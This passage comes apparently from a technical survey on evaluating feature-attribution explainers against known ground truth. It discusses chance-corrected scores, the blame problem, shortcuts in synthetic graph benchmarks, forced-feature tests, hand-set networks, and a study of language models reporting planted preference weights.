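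Chance levels differ between measures. A random ranking averages 0 on rank correlation, 1/D on rank agreement and, without ties, 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement. An explanation that credits all four columns equally has a share of 0.5 on the true features and a cosine similarity of 0.69, which makes B's 0.89 less impressive.

These differences can be mistaken for findings. Krishna and colleagues compared explainers on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, using k = 5. They report that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be somewhat higher than the other measures. Random rankings would show the same pattern, with an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71. Feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three.

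The score expected by chance also varies between tables, because Feng's tables have between 3 and 36 columns. If two columns are altered, a random ordering of the columns has an expected hit rate at 100% of 0.67 in the smallest table and 0.06 in the largest. This makes an average over all the tables hard to interpret.

One remedy is to rescale the score. If s is the score and π its chance level, the corrected score is

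(s − π) / (1 − π)

Top-k precision can be corrected for chance by subtracting the chance level and dividing by one minus that level, so a score at chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* proposed a chance-corrected overlap for comparing sets of selected columns. On the interaction table in the *AGOP-IxG* benchmark, 6 of 20 columns matter, so the chance level for top-k precision is 0.30. The correction lowers LIME's score from 0.367 to about 0.10 and AGOP-IxG's from 0.521 to about 0.32.

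Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, apply this correction to models that predict where proteins bind to DNA. Each letter in a 512-letter DNA sequence is a feature, and the true features are the letters of a motif, a short known pattern that the protein recognizes. The score is the overlap between the motif and the stretch of the same length with the most attribution. Across 268 proteins, the chance level ranged from 0.0118 to 0.0427, depending only on the length of the motif.

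An earlier study had treated the protein GATA1 as a partial failure. When GATA1 and four other proteins from that study were remeasured, GATA1 had the second-highest corrected score, 0.479. Its raw score, 0.502, was also second-highest, so the correction does not explain its high rank. The correction mattered more for interpreting the two lowest scores, 0.013 and 0.009, which turned out to be no better than chance.

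Random guessing is sometimes too weak a baseline. Han and Kim's stretches of DNA are centered on binding sites, so motifs tend to lie near the middle. Accounting for this raised the chance level for one protein from 0.0385 to 0.0697. In a table whose true features are the same in every row, the comparable baseline is a single ranking of features for the whole table. Permutation importance produces such a ranking and could score perfectly there, so a good score does not show that a local explainer has identified anything specific to a row.

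An explainer can also beat the chance level by luck when there are few rows. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) scores a random attribution for every image and uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the explainer beats the random scores by more than luck would produce.

### Signs and the choice of k

Top-k measures usually rank columns by the absolute value of their attributions, because otherwise a strong negative influence would come last. The share of attribution must also be calculated from absolute values. For applicant A in the loan table, SHAP's −5 for debt would otherwise cancel its +5 for income, and the two true features would have a share of 0 out of 5. With absolute values, their share is 10 out of 15.

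However, the score no longer reflects direction. An explanation that gave debt +5 would score just as well, although it would suggest that owing more had helped the applicant. Sign agreement detects this error, but only if the sign means the same thing in both lists. For example, Applicant C owes less than average, so SHAP correctly gives debt +5, while debt's coefficient in the formula is −1. If the coefficients are used as the true weights, SHAP's correct answer is counted as having the wrong sign.

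Researchers can also remove signs in more than one way. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), Arras, Osman and Samek scored explanations of a model that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes. For simple questions, the true features are the pixels of the object the question is about. Many explainers give each pixel three values, one per color, so they tried ten ways of merging these into one positive number and reported the best for each explainer and measure. Merging methods that squared the values did best on the share of attribution. Squaring gives large values more weight, and would raise B's share from 0.75 to 0.85 without changing its ranking.

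For their top-k measure, Arras and colleagues set k to the number of true features. This makes precision and recall equal, but users of a real explanation don't know how many features to take seriously. The measure also doesn't capture how clearly an explainer separates true features from false ones. An explanation of (0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23) would match A's perfect top-2 overlap even though it spreads attribution almost equally across all four columns. Its share of attribution, 0.53, would show this weak separation.

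OpenXAI avoids choosing k by computing its top-k measures for every possible k and taking the area under the curve. The area includes uninformative values, since feature agreement is always 1 when k equals the number of columns. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) instead estimates k for texts, where each word or part of a word is a feature. It also leaves out the features that no explainer selected, because agreement about irrelevant words would inflate the score. Scores for tables can be inflated in the same way. If only 5 of 20 columns matter, an explanation that names no columns is still correct about 75% of them.

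### Which rows to score

Researchers usually average these scores over many rows, including some where the model was wrong. If the true features come from the labeling formula, an explainer that correctly shows that the model used the wrong columns loses points for the model's mistake. To try to prevent this, Dembinsky and colleagues follow Fan and colleagues (2022) in scoring only correct and confident predictions.

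Arras and colleagues show how much the selection can matter. The next table gives the average share of attribution that five of their explainers place on the true pixels. Gradient uses the slope of the model's output, and SmoothGrad averages that slope over noisy copies of the image. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and Guided Backpropagation use special rules to pass a signal backward through the network.

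| Explainer | All correct answers | Correct, confidence above 0.99999 | Correct, large object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Requiring high model confidence raised every score and reversed the order of SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. Keeping only questions about large objects moved Gradient from last to second, although the score expected by chance is also higher for larger objects. The researchers conclude that the score partly reflects the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. They also chose each explainer's settings by its score on these questions, which users without a list of true features cannot do. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 with the starting point its inventors used, a black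 image.

The filter keeps the easy rows. A confidence filter removes borderline cases first, such as a loan applicant just below the cutoff, who has good reason to ask for an explanation. Requiring correct predictions removes the model's errors, which people often want explanations to help them find. Feng's test has a similar bias, because it scores only the altered rows that the detection model flagged as unusual.

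When labels are noisy, the filter also discards rows it should keep. In the XOR task, even a classifier that applied the formula would get the label wrong in about 37% of rows, and the filter would drop those rows although the classifier used the right columns. In invented data, researchers can avoid this by comparing predictions with the label that the formula makes more likely instead of the randomly drawn one.

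An explanation can be unstable even when the model's prediction is confident. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and rows, each time drawing a new random sample of 100 background rows, which SHAP uses to fill in missing features. In one example, a model confidently classified a loan applicant as a bad risk, but two runs of SHAP produced top-3 lists with no feature in common. At least one of those lists would score badly against any list of three true features, so a score from a single run depends partly on the random sample.

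## Does the model rely on the features that produced the labels?

Scoring an explanation against data-based truth is fair only if the model learned to use the features in the formula that produced the labels. Researchers know this formula, but they usually don't know what the trained model computes.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023) named this difficulty in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. When an explanation disagrees with the true features, either the explainer got the model wrong or the model learned something other than the formula, and the score doesn't show which. One of the paper's examples uses synthetic data from OpenXAI, in which the rows form clusters and each cluster has its own list of features that matter. A neural network trained on such data used the horizontal feature to separate one cluster from its neighbor, although that cluster's list omitted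 the feature. An explainer that correctly credited the feature would have been marked wrong.

The opposite error can occur when an explainer responds to patterns in the data regardless of how the model uses them. Its explanations can match the formula and score well even if the model ignores the formula. Akhavan Rahnama finds the blame problem in most other ways of evaluating local explanations, including comparisons with human explanations. The paper exempts only tests on models simple enough to read directly.

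### Redundant features, shortcuts and weak models

The main criticism of scoring against data-based truth comes from research on graphs, which are networks of nodes and edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network predicts something about a graph or one of its nodes, and an explanation marks the nodes or edges that mattered. Researchers often build test data by attaching a small pattern, called a motif, to a random graph, and then treat the motif as the true features. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) challenged this practice.

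In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) restate three of the pitfalls. Several rationales may lead to the correct label, and the model may use only one of them. The model may be a weak predictor that uses a different rationale. Or the true features may be so easy to find that a randomly chosen node or edge counts as a correct explanation. Agarwal and colleagues write that scoring a model's explanations against the ground-truth rationale is incorrect when the model doesn't rely on that rationale.

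Redundant features create the first of these problems, as payroll tax does in the loan table. Agarwal and colleagues respond by accepting more than one valid answer. Their score divides the number of features that the explanation and a valid answer share by the number that appear in either, and they keep the highest score across the valid answers. Suppose a loan model uses income and debt, and an explanation names tax and debt. Compared with income and debt alone, the explanation shares one feature out of three and scores 0.33. If the researcher also accepts tax and debt as a valid answer, the explanation scores 1, even though the model never uses tax. The rule avoids unfairly penalizing a faithful explanation, but it also gives a perfect score to an unfaithful one that names the other valid answer.

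It also requires researchers to know every valid answer. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examined a benchmark whose official correct explanation is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The house led to the right prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square alone and the triangle alone. The paper recommends searching for the most compact motif that is enough for a correct prediction and treating it as the correct explanation. However, the network may use a different one.

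A shortcut is a rule that the researcher did not intend but that predicts the labels as well as the intended one. *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) found shortcuts in three of the four synthetic graph datasets it tested. In BA2Motif, every graph contains either a house or a ring of five nodes, and the label records which. A house has six edges and a ring has five, so the graphs with houses have one more edge. Their nodes have 2.08 edges on average, compared with 2 in the graphs with rings. A model can classify every graph correctly from this average without detecting a house.

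Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of graph network (GESN, GIN and GC), all of which reached 100% accuracy on every dataset. The researchers then scored the explanations against two lists of true nodes, one with the nodes of the motif and the other with the nodes that have more than three edges, which raise the average. The score is the chance that an explainer ranks a true node above a false one, so guessing scores about 0.5. CAM is an explainer that calculates each node's contribution from the network's final sum.

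| Dataset | Network | Explainer | Score if the motif is true | Score if the average is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | GESN | CAM | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| BA2Motif | GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| BA2grid | GESN | CAM | 0.806 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid | GC | CAM | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| GridHouse | GIN | Integrated Gradients | 0.834 | 1.0 |
| GridHouse | GIN | CAM | 0.903 | 0.847 |

The same explanation can look perfect or worse than guessing, depending on which rule the researcher knows about. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN had learned the average and the other two networks had learned the motifs. The perfect scores support this, since an explainer is unlikely to match a list exactly by accident. But the researchers use explainers to identify what the networks learned, and on GridHouse the explainers give conflicting results for GIN. The researchers attribute the conflict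 to Integrated Gradients itself, because its use of slopes may favor well-connected nodes when the nodes carry no information of their own.

A model may be too weak to use the features that produced the labels. On the XOR task, where the score is x₁x₂, a logistic regression can't represent the product, so its coefficients end up near zero for every column. A faithful explainer will then rank the columns almost at random, even though the formula's list contains x₁ and x₂.

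### What high accuracy can establish

A researcher can detect some of these failures from the model's accuracy. If they know how the data were generated, they can calculate the best accuracy possible without a given column. A model that exceeds this on a large enough test set must be using the column. In the XOR task, no model can exceed 50% without both x₁ and x₂, so even a model with 60% accuracy must be using both.

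Accuracy doesn't always show which features a model uses. In the L2X version of the additive task, x₁ determines almost every label, so a model can be nearly as accurate as possible while ignoring the other three true features. In the loan table, a perfect model must use debt, but it needs only one of income and tax. High accuracy also can't show that a model ignores the noise columns, because a small weight on one of them may change very few predictions.

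In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier benchmark. Adebayo and colleagues had made a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal. Because their model was accurate when it saw only the background, they concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. The earlier result showed that the background was enough for the model to be accurate, but not that the model ignored the animal.

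Removing a feature and retraining doesn't reliably show whether the original model relied on that feature. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model may rely entirely on x₁ while a retrained model does equally well with x₂. From the unchanged accuracy, one would wrongly conclude that x₁ was unimportant to the original model.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Real tables often allow many models with nearly the same accuracy. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measure how much the models in such a set disagree about features. They worry that someone could pick a model because its explanation is convenient, and call this risk explanation hackability. For each feature, they calculate the share of near-best models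 that rank it among their top k. They then take the highest share and subtract it from 1:

hackability = 1 − max over features of (near-best models with the feature in their top k / all near-best models)

A value of 0.6 means that even the most widely shared feature is in the top k of only 40% of the models.

Woźnica and colleagues applied the measure to AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that train many models automatically, on 28 real tables with two-class outcomes. Their best models were almost equally good, with an average AUC of 0.856 for AutoGluon and 0.852 for H2O. At small tolerances, hackability was close to zero for AutoGluon on most tables, but clearly higher and more variable for H2O. It rose for both programs as the tolerance was increased to include models further from the best.

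A value near zero is only weak reassurance, because the models need to share just one of their top k features and can disagree about the rest. H2O's higher values may also partly reflect how the researchers measured importance. They shuffled columns for most models but used internal weights for H2O's neural networks, which made up 12.4% of H2O's near-best models at a tolerance of 1% and 29.9% at 15%.

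The real tables have no known formula, so they can't show which ranking is closer to the truth. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, adapts an invented example in which the formula is known:

credit score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

The four columns are independent and spread evenly over 0–50, 0–10, 0–24 and 0–1. Values spread evenly from 0 to L differ from their mean by L/4 on average, so the true mean size of the SHAP value for history is 2.5 × 50/4 = 31.25. Li generated 10,000 scores and trained five kinds of model, all of which had low error.

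| Column | Formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

The support vector machine and the convolutional network reverse the order of delinquencies and utilization. Li takes this as evidence that finite data can't determine which explanation is true, but the example supports the milder conclusion that a small prediction error is enough to reorder features of similar importance. Every model puts inquiries first and history second, and the two features that swap places differ by only 4% in the formula. The convolutional network's values match those of a model that makes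 the effect of history 13% too steep and has smaller errors in the other three effects. Such a model would still explain about 99% of the variation in the scores, yet a rank-based measure would penalize an explainer for reporting the changed order.

The disagreement should shrink as the models improve, because Li's columns are independent. It may persist when columns are redundant, such as income and tax in the loan table. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* reports a related effect. Graph networks that produce their own explanations gave inconsistent ones when trained from different random seeds, and the paper identifies redundancy as the root cause. Combining several networks reduced the inconsistency, but redundancy itself was hard to eliminate.

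### Forcing a model to use known features

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way around the blame problem, which is to change the data so that no model can be accurate without a particular feature. Their procedure for a task with two classes works as follows:

1. Keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features can now be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time. If r is 0.5, the labels are coin flips and the ceiling is 50%.
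2. Change part of each input according to its new label. For example, add a watermark to every image that is now positive and leave the others alone.
3. Train a model and check that its accuracy exceeds the ceiling. If it does, the model must be using the watermark.
4. Mark every part of the input that any of the changes could have affected, and measure the share of attribution that falls there.

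A model could exceed the ceiling by luck, but the risk is easy to calculate. On 200 test images with r = 0.5, the chance of getting 95% right without the watermark is below 1 in 10⁴⁰. With r = 0.9, the ceiling is 90% and that chance is just under 1%.

The fourth step covers all possible changes because a model can learn from something's absence. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when the watermark is missing there. A correct explanation of that prediction would highlight the empty top edge, but it would be scored as a mistake if the list contained only the bottom watermark. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks often left this possibility out.

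They tested the method in 2021 on photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They trained 100 image networks with r = 0.5, each with one of five artifacts: a watermark, blurring, added noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so they must have relied almost entirely on the artifact. None of the five explainers consistently put nearly all its attribution on the artifact. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. Spreading attribution evenly would have put 40% in those regions, so SHAP's score corrected for chance is about 0.48.

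The explainers detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. The network could become more accurate during training only by relying more on the artifact, but for most combinations of explainer and artifact, the share of attribution in the right region did not clearly rise with accuracy. SHAP on watermarks was the exception, but it worked better on more visible watermarks, and people need explainers most for artifacts they can't easily see.

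A second experiment used beer reviews with random labels. The researchers changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Its attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a review, were a popular form of explanation at the time. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention in the first run, and an average of 10.3% over eleven runs. The network mixed information between neighboring words before it applied attention, so weight on a nearby word may have carried information from an article, but someone reading the weights would still have missed the articles' importance.

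Models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better. Nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. They did worse when the researchers made the articles informative in one half of the review and uninformative in the other. Some then selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones, which would mislead a reader about what determined the prediction.

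Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their explainer before using it on a real model, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the explainer finds it.

### Planted weights in language models

The watermark test guarantees that a model uses a feature, but it doesn't set exact weights for several features at once. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tried to plant such weights in OpenAI's language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They then asked the models to report the weights, so each model served as its own explainer.

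The researchers invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos. A chooser's options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The chooser took the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each chooser, 5,000 in all, without including the weights. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

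Plunkett and colleagues had the models make 50 new choices for each chooser and used these choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. They asked each model in separate conversations how heavily it was weighting each attribute, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own choices.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
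| Learned weights and reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights and reports from the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and reported weights, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row measures how well the planting worked, and the second measures how well the reports describe the resulting model. Comparing the reports only with the planted weights would not have shown whether a bad score came from a poor report or from incomplete learning. The five learned weights are estimates from only 50 choices, and noise in them would tend to lower the correlations.

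The last row shows results after a second round of training, in which the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the choosers and tested them on the other half. The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new choosers, the correlation between the weights the models used and the weights they reported rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

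An accurate report doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves correctly without inspecting their decision process. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise notes that a model may be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences. If so, its reports could become wrong when something changes its choices but not the stored fact.

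Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, planted similar preferences in models and estimated how much each internal part contributed when a model made a choice and when it reported its preference weights. The two patterns of contributions were significantly more alike in models with accurate reports than in models with inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports rely on some of the same internal parts as the choices, at least for simple weighted sums.

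### What forcing leaves open

Even a perfectly accurate watermark model may respond to other features. Accuracy depends only on which class the model chooses, while many explainers analyze the probability it assigns. A network could label two watermarked birds correctly but be 99% confident about one and 80% confident about the other because of their plumage. An explainer would then be right to give the plumage some credit, although under the test nearly all the credit should go to the watermark. A score moderately below 100% could therefore reflect either an error by the explainer or the model's use of other features. The model's use of other features is a less plausible explanation for attention's near-chance score on the beer reviews.

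If the original labels remain partly informative, the artifact's correct share of the attribution is uncertain even in principle. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, for a perfect classifier, the artifact's share of the Shapley value for accuracy is at least 1.5 − r. With r = 0.8, any share from 70% to 100% is acceptable, so the test can detect only large errors.

A forced model also differs from the models people want explained because it has a single, deliberately dominant cue, whereas a model trained on ordinary data may combine many overlapping ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more natural-looking features. This would make the cues more realistic, but someone would still have to choose them in advance.

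Finally, forcing makes data-based and model-based truth agree by changing the data, so it tests faithfulness, not realism. In the bird experiment with r = 0.5, the correct explanation for a label is the artifact, which no one uses to tell two species of tern apart.

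## Can the true features be read off the model itself?

Researchers can also take the true features from the model itself instead of planting them in the data. The list then describes what the model uses, even if the model never learned the formula behind the labels. If an explanation doesn't match the list, the error is in the explainer and not the model, as long as the researcher and the explainer use the same definition of an important feature. Their definitions often differ.

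### Coefficients

Regressions are the easiest models to read. OpenXAI, a public benchmark released in 2022, includes a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. OpenXAI treats the model's coefficients as the true weights and compares the explanation of every row with that same list. Neural networks have no such coefficients, so for them OpenXAI alters the columns an explanation ranks highest or lowest and measures how far the prediction moves.

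In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran OpenXAI on four tables of data on lending, income and criminal justice. They compared seven explainers, including one that produced random numbers. For logistic regression, the six measures based on coefficients disagreed considerably. They also report that no existing measure reliably separated the random explainer from the rest.

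Their main objection is that a local explanation should depend on the row, while the coefficients are the same for every row. For example, suppose the loan model 2 × income − debt scores a new applicant with an income of 26 and a debt of 40, where the averages are 25 and 35. SHAP assigns 2 × (26 − 25) = 2 to income and −(40 − 35) = −5 to debt. Debt moved this applicant's score more, but income has the larger coefficient, so SHAP's correct answer would count as a mistake under a ranking by coefficients.

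The same list of coefficients is correct for an explainer that reports slopes. The slope of a logistic regression's output for column j is p(1 − p) times the column's coefficient, where p is the predicted probability. Since p(1 − p) is the same for every column, a slope-based explainer matches the ranking of the coefficients in every row. Comparing explanations with the coefficients is therefore too easy a test for some local explainers, while for others the coefficients are a poor ground truth.

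*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) shows how to convert between the definitions. LIME standardizes the columns before it fits its linear model, so its coefficient for a column has to be divided by that column's standard deviation before it can be compared with the model's. If the model's coefficient for income is 2 and incomes have a standard deviation of 5, LIME should report about 10. For SHAP, the true value is the model's coefficient times the difference between the input's value in that column and the column's average.

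Rawal and colleagues also object that the scores barely depend on the model. Suppose a model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3. Any explanation that gives both columns positive weight, with more on the first, gets a perfect score on OpenXAI's six measures. The same explanation would also get a perfect score if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, where the second column hardly matters, or 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as the first. A follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applies the argument to models with similar predictions. Someone choosing between two such models would want to know how differently they weigh the columns, which these scores would not show.

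This second objection applies only to measures that keep just order and sign. An explanation of (0.7, 0.3) has a cosine similarity of 1 with the first model's coefficients, but only 0.92 and 0.93 with those of the other two. A better measure would fix that problem, but it would not make a fixed list suitable for SHAP.

### Models built as sums

Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth*, generated classifiers with known logic instead of training them. For tables, he defined a column's true attribution separately for each row, as the slope of the known function at that row. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, point out that a column's slope and its contribution can have opposite signs. If a model computes x² and x is −3, the slope is −6, but the column adds 9 to the output. An explainer that correctly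 reported a positive contribution would be marked down. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add that classifiers like Guidotti's can only test explainers that work from inputs and outputs, since there is no trained network to look inside.

Carmichael and Scheirer use models whose output is a sum of separate terms:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)

Each term uses only some of the columns, and its value for a given row is its true contribution to the prediction. The terms can be curves or small neural networks, as long as the model adds up their results.

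LIME and SHAP give one number per column, which makes it hard to check their credit for a term that uses two columns. In the model x₁ + x₂x₃, the product has a known value but no obvious division between x₂ and x₃. Carmichael and Scheirer's matching procedure links each term to the columns it uses, groups whatever is connected, and compares totals within each group. Here it compares the credit for x₁ with x₁, and the combined credit for x₂ and x₃ with x₂x₃. An explainer that gave x₂ all the credit for the product would not lose any points. If every column were connected to every other, any explanation with the right total would get a perfect score, so the 2021 paper also reports a score for how finely the groups match, which is 0.75 out of 1 for this model.

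They first tried five explainers on 2,000 randomly generated formulas. Errors grew as the formulas gained columns and interactions. The explainers also often failed to produce any explanation. SHAP produced one for 91% of the formulas and LIME for only 39%. The larger formulas that LIME could handle were simple, which made it seem to improve as the number of columns rose.

They then trained additive models on real data. The next table gives the average cosine distance from the true contributions, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no relation. A generalized additive model (GAM) is a sum of smooth curves. PDP averages the model's predictions with one column fixed at the row's value, and MAPLE fits a local linear model using decision trees. SHAPR, the version of SHAP for correlated columns, could not handle two of the datasets.

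| Data | Model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO home loans | GAM | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
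| FICO home loans | Neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| MNIST digits | Neural network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP's near-perfect scores follow largely from the definitions. When SHAP reveals a column, only the terms in that column's group change, so the credits within a group always add up to the group's value minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before they compare, so marginal SHAP would have zero error on any of these models if it were computed exactly. The test therefore measures only how well the software approximates marginal SHAP. SHAPR uses conditional values, which spread credit among correlated columns and so would differ from the correct answer even without estimation errors. This is a reason to expect SHAPR to do worse than SHAP, a result that Carmichael and Scheirer find surprising.

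The failures of the other explainers can still matter in practice. One column in the Boston data is based on the share of Black residents in each town, and the neural network used it to predict house prices. SHAP tracked the column's contribution closely. LIME recovered only its average, and MAPLE didn't detect it, so someone who relied on MAPLE could have concluded that the network didn't use race. Carmichael and Scheirer say their test can expose a bad explainer but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models.

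### Networks with hand-set weights

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network shows a single behavior, much as a unit test in programming checks one function. The simplest network outputs a weighted sum of its input columns. In the conflict test, some columns cancel the effect of others. For example, a patient's normal temperature is no longer reassuring if they have just taken a drug that lowers fever. In the interaction test, a yes-or-no column determines the weight of another column. Other networks compute logical rules such as AND and OR.

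Lee and colleagues usually find a column's true attribution by setting the column to 0 and recording the change in the output. If two columns work together, they remove one and then the other, and the result depends on which they remove first.

Suppose that in the conflict test x would add 3 to the output, but c cancels it. Lee and colleagues remove c first, which raises the output from 0 to 3, so c gets −3. Removing x then gives x +3. In the interaction test they remove x first. Suppose x is 2 and its weight is 3 because c is 1; if c were 0, the weight would be 1. Removing x lowers the output from 6 to 0, so x gets 6. Removing c afterward changes nothing, so c gets 0. The column that sets the weight always gets 0 in this test's official truth. If they had removed c first, c would have received 4 and x 2.

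Shapley values average over both orders. They are 1.5 and −1.5 in the conflict example, and 4 for x and 2 for c in the interaction example. An explainer that computed them exactly would get less than full marks on both tests.

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. Each cell in the next table gives the mean squared error for the hand-set network, followed by the error for the trained one. Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP are two ways of estimating Shapley values.

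| Explainer | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.033 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.034 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.010 / 0.034 |
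| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.352 / 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.064 / 0.063 |

Every explainer handled the weighted sum. On the interaction test, three explainers had an error of 0.000 on the hand-set network. Shapley sampling did not, although it had the lowest error on the conflict test. Its error on the interaction test is at least partly due to what was chosen as the truth. Kernel SHAP did much worse than Shapley sampling on several tests although both estimate the same quantity, so the estimation probably causes much of Kernel SHAP's error.

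Hand-set networks may not resemble trained ones. On the conflict test, the three slope-based explainers did far better on the trained network. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a cancellation in the hand-set network shuts off a hidden unit completely, so the slope is zero and neither column gets any credit. A trained network probably spreads the same behavior over many units, some of which still respond. On OR, Input×Gradient's error was about 50 times larger for the hand-set network than for the trained one. A developer who chose an explainer from the hand-set results alone could easily reject one that works tolerably on real networks. The trained results aren't a fully reliable check either, because Lee and colleagues scored them against the same ground truth even though the trained networks had not learned every behavior exactly.

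Tests with known answers are also good for finding software bugs. One hand-set network has columns that can't affect its prediction, but the popular library Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave them so much credit that its error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalization step that Captum applied in the wrong place. Applying the step where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended reduced the error to zero.

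### Removing a component

Interventions produce a truth for networks that nobody can read. The researcher removes a component of the input and records the change in the model's output:

g = f(x) − f(x without the component)

Hesse and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds from which they could delete the beak, wings or other parts. They also trained the model on birds with missing parts, so that a wingless bird would resemble its training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method in September 2026 to black-and-white silhouettes, time series made from the birds' outlines, and tables. The method determines the true features from the model's own responses, so the model doesn't have to be accurate. Their time-series model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 0.63.

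Their table has three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A row belongs to the positive class if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

A neural network learned this almost perfectly. There is no natural way to delete a column from a table, so they lowered each value by one step instead, which keeps the altered row within the range of the data.

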